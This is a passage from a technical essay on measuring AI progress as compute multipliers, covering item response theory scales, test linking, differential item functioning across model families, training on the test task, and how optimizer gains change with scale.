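Estimating everything together lets a few thinly tested new benchmarks influence the whole scale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, avoided this by fitting in two stages. Zhu wanted to know how fast AI prices have fallen after allowing for quality, and needed a measure of quality for 782 models with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The model is

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

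with θ for the model's capability, d for difficulty and a for discrimination. GPQA Diamond fixes the scale, with a = 1 and d = 0.

The first stage uses only ten anchor benchmarks. Each needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from later models, so that it connects the two periods. Scores among the newer models also had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which excludes saturated tests. The second stage adds the other benchmarks by fixed-parameter calibration, so a new benchmark with a dozen scores can't distort the link between old and new models.

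Working in logits can give too much weight to small differences near the ceiling. Zhu's model assumes the same amount of noise in logits at every score, so a rise from 99% to 99.5% counts for as much as one from 50% to 67%. The method behind the live index allows about five times as much noise in logits at 99% as at 50%, so it gives small differences near the ceiling much less weight. Zhu's anchor rule excludes the worst cases from the first stage but not the second.

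Faults in the fixed anchors affect everything else on the scale, so Zhu audited them. One test could check nine of the ten anchors, and six of those behaved differently for older and newer models, possibly because their questions had leaked. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but greatly changed the estimated fall in prices. With all ten anchors, Zhu's main estimate was a fall of about 40% a year, or 0.51 in natural logarithms. Removing the six lowered the yearly rate by 0.40 or 0.51 under two of the three methods of allowing for error in the capability estimates, and by a statistically uncertain 0.17 under the third.

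Under the first two treatments, the part of the price fall that came from rising capability shrank to about half. The six anchors must have stretched the gains over time relative to the differences between models on sale together, because shrinking the whole scale evenly would have raised the price of each unit of capability to compensate.

Compute estimates have the same problem, because Δb/k also compares gains over time with differences between models of one generation. If removing suspect benchmarks halved Δb and left k unchanged, the sixfold yearly fall would become 2.4-fold. This calculation does not correct the Rosetta estimate, which uses different benchmarks and a different fit. A near-perfect rank correlation between two versions of a scale is often used to show that the scale is robust, but it is no evidence that both versions would give the same N.

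### Working from individual questions

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models itself, so it has their answers to individual questions, which most forecasters lack. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, put 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks. CAISI fitted the Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination. It weights benchmarks equally within each domain and weights the five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally, so a domain with more questions doesn't count for more. It also controls the scaffolds and token budgets, which meets much of the equal-conditions requirement.

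CAISI reports capability in Elo-style points, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap, placing V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them aren't public. V4 Pro did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported. So the choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by a factor of four, far more than the error of ± 28 points would suggest.

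Question-level data also don't help when the questions are too easy. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, all five models in the results table scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI ran these tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and notes that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That is a big difference near the ceiling, since going from 90% to 98% on our example curve takes about 13 times the compute. CAISI does keep older benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam in the fit, which helps connect recent models with earlier ones.

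CAISI's scale measures capability but doesn't convert it to compute. To get N from it, someone would have to test a family of reference models with known training compute on the same questions and estimate k, as with the Rosetta scale.

### Building model size into the scale

Capability scales often mostly measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 open models and 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and was moderately related to the number of parameters. In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, the logarithm of the parameter count influences five separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The model also allows for errors specific to each task.

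In this version, which included size, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns had also corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to logits. A model with the converted scores and no information on size gave nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared mostly because of the change of scale. An apparent general ability in raw percentages can partly be an effect of floors and ceilings.

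Kearns then tested prediction by estimating capabilities from 18 sets of tasks, learning how they related to the lowest 80% of scores on the 19th, and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an established method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Using capabilities clearly improved on size alone, but the improvement over principal components wasn't statistically significant.

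For compute claims, it is safer to estimate capability without using system size. A statistical model that assumes capability follows size will tend to pull the estimate for an unusually efficient system towards the average for its size, especially if that system has few scores. This shrinks the departure from average that N measures. The Epoch index estimates capability from benchmark scores alone, and the Rosetta calculation brings in compute afterwards.

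### When there are too few models, or the wrong mix

Standard IRT software assumes many test takers, a limited number of questions, and abilities that roughly follow a bell curve. AI data often have only a few dozen models and thousands of questions, with the models split into a weak cluster and a strong one. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They took question properties and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three IRT models. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they checked whether four estimation methods could recover the values they had put in.

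The older methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones, including the neural-network method that Zhou and colleagues used on 12 models, were practical at that size but could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or their capabilities didn't follow a bell curve. Simulations are the right tool for testing these methods because nobody knows the true capabilities of real models.

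A wrong assumption about the distribution of capabilities can bias N. Suppose the software assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a strong model's answers point to a capability 2 logits above the average, with a standard error of 0.5. The best estimate under that assumption is 2/(1 + 0.5²), or 1.6, because the software attributes part of the high score to luck. If the model belongs to a separate cluster of strong models around 2, this estimate is about 0.4 logits too low, which is a factor of 1.8 in compute on our example curve. The Epoch index avoids this particular bias by treating all capabilities over a wide range as equally likely in advance. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) also drops the bell curve, and gives each model a separate capability for each subject.

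With enough models, estimates of question difficulty can be very consistent. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) randomly split 1,000 open models into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions separately from each group. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. However, the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones and just 50 combinations of family and size. Both groups therefore contained much the same families, so their agreement doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of model.

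A forecaster can run a small version of Jiang and colleagues' test on any capability scale before using it for a compute claim. The forecaster treats the fitted capabilities and difficulties as true, generates artificial scores with the same entries missing as in the real table, refits the scale and recalculates N. If repeated runs give values of N from 2 to 20 when the true multiplier is 6, the scale can't support a more precise claim than that, even if every assumption behind it is correct.

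## Testing whether the link holds for every group of models

Linking the tests with six anchor models gave a compute multiplier, N, of about 8.4. Suppose the analyst repeats the calculation with anchors from another model family and finds that the old test is easier than the new one by 0.4 logits instead of 0.9. The technique's score of 62% on the new test then matches 71% on the old one instead of 80%, and N falls to 3.9.

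A link that depends on the choice of anchors in this way fails the population invariance requirement. Exam boards usually check it by comparing groups such as men and women. In a compute claim, the two groups are the reference models and the models that use the technique, so the difference between them is what the analyst wants to measure. A technique that helps with some questions more than others changes the link, as with the chemistry and law questions in MMLU.

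Suppose the old test is half mathematics and half factual recall, and the new test is 80% mathematics. Reference models score equally well in both subjects, so they get the same score on both tests. A technique adds one logit in mathematics and nothing in recall. It raises a model that would have scored 50% in both subjects to 73% in mathematics, so the model scores 68% on the new test and 62% on the old one. On our example curve, N is 3.3 on the new test and 2.1 on the old one. A link based on reference models, however many there are, would convert the model's 68% on the new test to 68% on the old one, instead of the 62% it scores.

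Each multiplier is correct for its own test, but 3.3 would be too high a claim for the old one.

In general, if two groups' links differ by δ logits, the multipliers differ by a factor of

10^(δ/slope)

where the slope is the number of logits that the reference curve gains with each tenfold increase in compute. With a slope of 1.5, a difference of 0.5 logits is a factor of 2.2, which is the ratio of 8.4 to 3.9. On GPQA Diamond's flatter curve, which has a slope of about 0.48 near a score of 50%, the same 0.5 logits would be a factor of 11.

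### Measuring how much the link varies

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how far a link differs between groups. The first applies to a single score x on the new test:

RMSD(x) = √(Σ_c w_c [e_c(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y

Here e_c(x) is the old-test score that group c's own link matches to x, and e(x) is the score that the link for everyone matches to x. The weight w_c is usually the group's share of the test takers, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of everyone's scores on the old test. A value of 0.15 means the groups' links typically differ from the overall link by 15% of a standard deviation at that score. The second measure, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root.

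Testers usually compare the result with a "difference that matters" of half a score point, because rounding would hide anything smaller. In *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008) compared men and women on two forms of a 40-question licensing exam. The standard deviation was 7.17 points, so the threshold in standard deviation units was 0.5/7.17, or about 0.07. Both measures were below it. The first was at most 0.05 at every score, and the second was 0.01.

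These measures have errors of their own, so the link may not pass as easily as it seems to. With more than 5,000 people taking each form, the standard error of the overall figure was 0.02, which left the figure safely below the threshold. For individual scores, the standard error was as high as 0.10, and at most scores the 95% confidence interval extended past the threshold. When the researchers reduced the sample to 500, the standard error of the overall figure rose to at least 0.10, which is more than the threshold itself.

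An analyst needs a threshold based on compute, because half a point has no special meaning for a benchmark. Suppose an error of a factor of 1.2 in N is tolerable. On our example curve, that error equals 0.12 logits, or about 2.2 points at a score of 76%. If old-test scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, as they did among the six anchors, dividing 2.2 by 25 gives a threshold of 0.09.

In the worked case, the overall link is 0.65 logits when the two families have equal weight, which converts 62% to 76%. The families' own links convert 62% to 80% and 71%, so the RMSD is about 0.18, twice the threshold.

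A gap of 0.5 logits between two families' links is still weak evidence that the families really differ. If each family has six anchors with the same scatter, each link has a standard error of 0.25 logits, and the standard error of the gap is 0.35. A gap of 0.5 or more would occur by chance about one time in five. The RMSD also can't be negative, so noise tends to push it up. Two families of six models with identical true links would have an average RMSD of about 0.10. An analyst would need about 24 anchors per family to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 logits.

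The choice between 8.4 and 3.9 also depends on which models the links describe. N depends on how the reference recipe scores, so if the first six anchors came from that recipe, 8.4 remains the best estimate for the new test. If the second family uses the technique, 3.9 estimates the multiplier on the old test, because such a model would typically score 71% there. If neither set of anchors closely resembles the reference models, the analyst should report both figures.

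### Testing individual questions

When the link differs for one group, the cause is often particular questions. Psychometricians look for differential item functioning (DIF), where a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. A question shows DIF if models with the technique do better on it than their overall ability would explain, so these models can do better on every question without any DIF.

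Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a test that works like this when we apply it to two groups of models:

1. Fit the Rasch model separately to each group's answers, which gives two estimates of every question's difficulty.
2. Choose anchor questions that seem to behave alike in both groups, and subtract their average shift in difficulty from every question's shift.
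3. Divide each remaining shift by its standard error.
4. Flag the questions whose shifts are too large to be chance, allowing for the number of questions tested. Without that allowance, a 5% test on 500 questions would flag about 25 even if none had DIF.

Suppose the anchor questions look 0.6 logits easier for the models with the technique than for the reference models. A geometry question has a difficulty of 1.0 for the reference models and −0.8 for the models with the technique, a difference of 1.8 logits. Subtracting the 0.6 leaves a shift of 1.2. With 100 models in each group, the standard error of this shift is at best about 0.28, so the shift is clearly real, but with 12 in each group the standard error is about 0.8, and the same shift could easily be chance.

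Dhar and colleagues compared language versions of the same benchmarks, with English as the baseline. They gave 102 models 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from a multilingual edition of MMLU in seven languages. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had significant DIF. After correcting for some languages being harder overall, the average shift was 1.14 logits on the maths problems and 1.50 on MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest in maths, at 63%.

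These differences show that questions with the same intended content can behave very differently. They don't measure how much DIF a training technique causes, because they are differences between translations answered by the same models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

If the shifts in the maths problems were independent and averaged zero, they would partly cancel. A link based on all 250 problems would then have an error of about 0.09 logits from this source, which is a factor of 1.15 in compute on our example curve. With 20 anchor questions, the error would be about 0.32 logits, or a factor of 1.6. A technique that helps a whole subject is worse for a link, because the shifts in that subject all have the same sign, so using more questions doesn't cancel them.

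### How much model families differ

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their statistical model for the chance of a correct answer has three parts:

logit(P) = ability term + easiness of the question + family effect

The ability term allows for many different abilities, and the family effect is whatever advantage a family still has on that question. On each of five benchmarks, they kept the half of the questions on which the families differed least, weighted these to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using models from one set of owners and ranked models from the other owners, so that the questions weren't chosen to fit the models being ranked.

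The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random halves with the same mix of questions reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On WinoGrande, however, both kinds of subset reversed about a third.

The 47% was on MMLU-Pro, where the original order of two nearly tied models predicted their order on the selected questions only slightly better than chance. The selected questions aren't a more accurate test, though, and a family may do well on the other questions because its models really are better at something. Part of the effect is also unrelated to families, since nearly tied models from the same family swapped places about 10 percentage points more often on the selected questions than on random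 halves. For models from different families, the increase was 7 to 18 points larger.

No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so an analyst can't correct for the effect by adjusting each family's scores by a fixed amount. The effect mainly matters for claims of small compute multipliers. On our example curve, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to a factor of 1.06 in compute at a score of 50% and 1.19 at 90%. A multiplier of 1.1 based on models from different families could therefore depend on which questions the benchmark's makers included, but a multiplier of 10 is far too large for a one-point difference to explain.

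Whole benchmarks can favour particular developers by more than that. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

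Even modest specialization can greatly change a link between two such benchmarks. Suppose Claude models perform 0.3 logits above their general capability on coding and 0.3 logits below it on images, and Gemini models do the reverse. A link from GeoBench to SWE-bench Verified would then differ by 1.2 logits between the two developers, which is a factor of 6.3 in compute on our example curve.

### When one training change helps unevenly

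Model families differ in many ways at once, so it is useful to see what a single change does. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, let a network learn the scale of its weight matrices, which the training settings otherwise largely determine. (These multipliers are numbers inside the network and have nothing to do with compute multipliers.) They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with and without the change, using two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

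| Benchmark | Gain with the Adam optimizer | Gain with the Muon optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1.15 | −0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 1.66 | 0.36 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.33 | 3.39 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.75 | 2.61 |
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 1.55 | 0.80 |
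| Average | 1.21 | 1.10 |

With Muon, the unmodified model scored 48.0% on both MMLU and GSM8K. The change raised its GSM8K score to 50.6% and left its MMLU score at 48.0%. If both benchmarks followed our example curve, N would be 1.0 on MMLU and about 1.17 on GSM8K. An analyst who had only the MMLU score and a link based on unmodified models would conclude that the change had no effect on the GSM8K score.

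Velikanov and colleagues suggest that the change helps reasoning more than knowledge, but say this needs more investigation. The Adam results support the idea less well, since GSM8K gained less than MMLU. Some of the unevenness is probably noise. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, offer a clue about which changes are most likely to alter a link. They evaluated more than 6,000 checkpoints, or snapshots of models saved during training, and plotted each one's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. The points followed a curve of the form

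L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are constants. Such a curve is a link between two tests, with scores in units of loss. The researchers then changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see whether the curve moved.

Changing the pretraining data changed the link a lot. Switching from a transformer, the usual design for language models, to a very different design called Mamba made little difference. Model size, the length of text the model could process and the optimizer settings mattered even less. The table shows four models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The Pile, C4 and FineWeb-Edu are collections of text. A lower loss is better.

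| Training data | Design | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | Llama (transformer) | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama (transformer) | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

All four models do about equally well on FineWeb-Edu, but the models trained on C4 are clearly better on HellaSwag, and those trained on The Pile are clearly better on MMLU. So no single link from FineWeb-Edu to either benchmark could be right for both training sets.

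A link is therefore safer when the claim is about a new architecture and both groups of models learned from the same text than when the claim is about a new data mix. But this evidence comes from small models with ordinary pretraining and doesn't cover reasoning training. It also concerns loss on the correct answer, which can behave differently from accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one exception, in which gradually adding layers to a network during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. The uneven gains from learnable multipliers may be another, if they are not just noise.

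### Training on the test task

Training data can favour a benchmark without containing any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the growing use of training data that resembles benchmark tasks. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores.

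They tested 56 models that had not gone through a separate instruction-tuning stage, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare older and newer models at equal compute, they fitted

accuracy = α max(0, log C − c) + θT + r

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. T is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

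They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 training questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths examples. The difference between older and newer models shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

These leads can look like large compute multipliers. If scores rose by 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, a lead of 7.3 points would give an N of 2.3 and a lead of 19.1 points would give 9. A difference of 0.5 points would give only 1.06. The researchers measured progress since November 2023 by the area between two curves showing the best accuracy at each level of compute. After the fine-tuning, that area was about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K. (This ratio of areas is not a ratio of multipliers.)

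Two further experiments support their explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, those models gained a lead over their original versions similar to the one the newer models had. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage under the standard scoring method, which selects the answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Scoring MMLU by likely continuation instead removed most of their lead. Practice with multiple-choice questions can explain this pattern more easily than memorized test questions can.

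The case is weaker for GSM8K. Fine-tuning on 600,000 maths examples may teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models could then have caught up by gaining mathematical ability that the newer ones already had, in which case the newer models' original lead reflected a real difference in ability.

Equal practice can also improve the reference curve. Without it, the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, so their scores gave no information about the effect of compute. With 64,000 practice examples, older models started to rise above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10²². A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%.

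Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

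After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor was related to pretraining compute. Much of these models' apparent specialization therefore seems to come from how much they have practiced each kind of task. This is encouraging, because benchmarks that measure mostly the same thing are easier to link. But, as with Zhu's anchors, close agreement in rankings is weak evidence about N. If the new test were one logit harder than the old one for models with the technique and two logits harder for all others, the rankings could still agree well even though the two groups' links differed by a factor of 4.6 in compute.

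The method also has practical limits. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters. Each benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. Outsiders often can't fine-tune closed models, so they can't make this adjustment for most claims about the leading systems.

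### Whether preparation should count

A developer could reply that good preparation is part of what makes a technique valuable. Users want a model to answer their questions and don't care whether its skill came from a better architecture or from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as malpractice. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organizers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

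The reply is reasonable if the claim is about the finished model. It is much weaker if the claim is that a developer without the technique would need N times the compute, because that developer could also train its model on practice material. Three passes through the MMLU practice material come to about 90 million tokens, which adds less than 0.005% to the training compute of a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. If that closes the gap, a sensible developer would do it rather than pay for 2.3 times the compute.

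But equal preparation can remove the effect the analyst is trying to measure. Suppose the technique is reasoning training and the analyst gives the reference models the same training before the test. They now have the technique too, so N will be close to 1 however useful it is. The practice material should teach the format of the test and leave out whatever the technique is supposed to add. The two are hard to separate when the technique is itself a new set of training data.

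One way to judge such cases is to check how far the gain carries over to tasks the developer didn't train for. The newer models' lead on MMLU mostly disappeared when the researchers changed how they scored the answers, which suggests much of the lead came from skill with the format. A gain in mathematics would be better evidence of mathematical ability if it remained on newly written problems, both with and without answer options.

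Zhang and colleagues recommend direct testing for judging whether a model is ready to use, and equal preparation for judging what a model could do after further training. A compute claim can include both kinds of result. For example, a developer might report an N of 9 for the models as released and 1.1 after equal practice, and say which tests and practice material produced each figure. Someone choosing a model to use as it is would care about the 9. A forecaster estimating how quickly general methods are improving should use the 1.1, provided the practice didn't teach the technique itself.

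An analyst who can't fine-tune the models can still check how much N depends on the anchors. The simplest way is to leave out one developer's models at a time, recalculate the link and report the range of multipliers. It also helps to fit separate links for models with and without techniques of the same kind, such as reasoning training. If only two or three models with the technique have scores on both tests, plotting each one against the reference models' link is better than fitting a line to them. If all of them fall about half a logit below that link, as in the worked case, the analyst should state separate multipliers for the two tests.

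## Checking whether the multiplier holds at other amounts of compute

Developers test most techniques on small models and then use them in large ones. A technique with a compute multiplier of 1.5 in training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP may have a larger multiplier in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or may provide no benefit. A single N describes the technique only if the multiplier is the same at every amount of compute.

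### When one number is enough

Let f be the reference curve and h the technique's curve, both as functions of log₁₀C. The multiplier is constant exactly when

h(log₁₀C) = f(log₁₀C + log₁₀N) for every C

On a graph with log compute on the horizontal axis, the technique's curve is then the reference curve shifted left by log₁₀N. Rescaling the scores changes both sides of the equation in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether two curves are parallel in this sense, just as it doesn't affect N.

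The vertical gap between the curves does depend on the scale. Suppose N is 4 everywhere and the reference models follow our example curve, with a score of 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP. The technique raises that score to 71%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it raises the score from 95.3% to 98.0%. The gain shrinks from 21 percentage points to less than 3, but the technique is still worth four times the compute.

Researchers often describe loss with a power law, L = E + A·C^(−a), where E is the lowest loss that any model could reach on that text. Suppose a technique changes the exponent from a to b and leaves E alone. Setting the two losses equal gives

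N = N₀(C/C₀)^(b/a − 1)

where C is the technique's compute and N₀ is the multiplier at some starting point C₀. The table shows three techniques that all have an N of 1.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, when the reference exponent is 0.10:

| Technique's compute (FLOP) | N if b = 0.09 | N if b = 0.10 | N if b = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10²² | 0.95 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
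| 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.38 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The three techniques perform equally well in a test at 10²⁰ FLOP, since each lowers the loss above the floor by 4%. A developer who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would choose the technique that is worst at 10²⁶.

When N varies, it also matters which model's compute the claim refers to. With b = 0.11, N is 3.8 when the technique's model uses 10²⁴ FLOP, but 3.3 when the reference model uses that much.

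### Three answers from optimizer research

The best controlled evidence comes from research on optimizers, where researchers can change the optimizer while keeping the network and data the same. They compare losses on the same text, so they don't have to link any tests. The standard optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo are newer optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each number separately.

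*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives and found that the best ones lost most of their advantage as models grew. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up and found a steady advantage. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) introduced ADANA, an optimizer whose memory of past steps lengthens during training, and found that its advantage grew with scale.

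| Study | Parameters | N relative to AdamW | Settings for the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | Falls from about 1.4 to 1.1 | A formula fitted to searches at up to 0.5 billion |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | Stays near 1.4 | A rule from theory, applied to settings tuned at 0.19 billion |
| Ferbach and colleagues | 0.05 to 2.6 billion | Rises to about 1.4 | A formula fitted to searches at up to about 0.7 billion |

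Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement. The two most important settings are the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and weight decay, which controls how much each step shrinks them. Many earlier papers had used the same AdamW recipe as their baseline, and changing only its learning rate made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Several of those papers had claimed speedups of about 2x, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for the entire speedup.

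Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a change of about 40% in compute. They derived how the learning rate should change with network width, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. When they applied both rules, Muon kept its advantage. When they scaled Muon's settings in a way that suits AdamW, its N fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters, close to what Wen and colleagues found.

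That resemblance may not be a coincidence. Wen's team adjusted AdamW's weight decay as the models grew but kept Muon's fixed, because a single value had worked nearly as well as the best one at every size up to half a billion parameters. They also ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their formula, but only for AdamW. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Batch size, the amount of text in each training step, is a less likely cause because Wen's batches were larger, which should have helped Muon.

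The studies also calculate N differently. Wen's team kept the model's size fixed and asked how much more text AdamW would need, while the other two studies let the model and the text grow together. The two methods give similar results at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula for loss as a function of model size and data, lowering the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model by 0.02 gives an N of 1.15 by the first method and 1.17 by the second. With eight times as much text, the first method gives 1.30, because more text helps a model of fixed size less and less. This may partly explain why Wen's speedups rose with the amount of text even as they fell with model size.

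ADANA's growing advantage depends on a setting too. With one value of the parameter that limits the influence of past steps, its gains diminished with scale, and with a slightly higher value they increased. Muon's gains diminished in the same experiments. The learning rates for the largest models were extrapolated guesses for every optimizer, so the upward trend is least certain where it matters most. (The "40%" saving that Ferbach and colleagues report is an N of 1.4, which means that ADANA needs 29% less compute.)

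*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows that tuning can change both the size of a multiplier and its trend. A variant of Muon with changing weight decay had an N of 1.52 over ordinary Muon when both used the same settings, but 1.03 after Xin tuned each separately. As the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, the gap in loss at shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte. Compute rose about 63-fold over that range, so a constant N would produce roughly this shrinkage if the exponent is 0.1. The gap after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051, which implies that the true N was growing. However, these models are tiny, and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes.

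The two studies that tuned Muon most carefully are both consistent with an N between 1.1 and 1.4 at around a billion parameters, but they disagree about larger models. If the fall from 1.4 to 1.1 continued at the same rate, N would reach 1 at about 3 billion parameters, and Wen's own fitted curves put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. Developers have since trained trillion-parameter models with Muon, which shows that it works at that size but not how much compute AdamW would have needed.

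### Changes that alter the exponent

Most changes to a training recipe seem to shift the curve without changing its slope much. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found an exception when they added layers to a network partway through training. They tuned each design separately as they scaled it up, to rule out the problem that affects optimizer studies. To match the grown network, the standard design needed 1.55 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹. Extrapolating their curves gives 2.7 times at 10²⁵, so the multiplier grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute.

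They tested the curves by training a model with eight times more compute than any they had used for fitting, and its loss matched their prediction. The figure of 2.7 is correct only if the same curves hold for almost another four orders of magnitude of compute. The new model also matched a 2020 version of GPT-3 on a set of language benchmarks while using about 20 times less compute. Its advantage over a standard network trained in the same way was only a factor of 1.8, so most of the 20-fold difference reflects other improvements since 2020.

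An optimizer could also change the exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) studies a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. With ordinary gradient descent, the model learned the strongest patterns in the data first and neglected the weak ones, while with methods resembling Muon it learned both at similar speeds. In a setting meant to resemble language, this raised the exponent for model size from about 0.12 to 0.31. Taken literally, that would multiply the advantage by about 40 with every tenfold increase in model size. No effect like this appears in the experiments with real language models, so the result shows only that it is possible.

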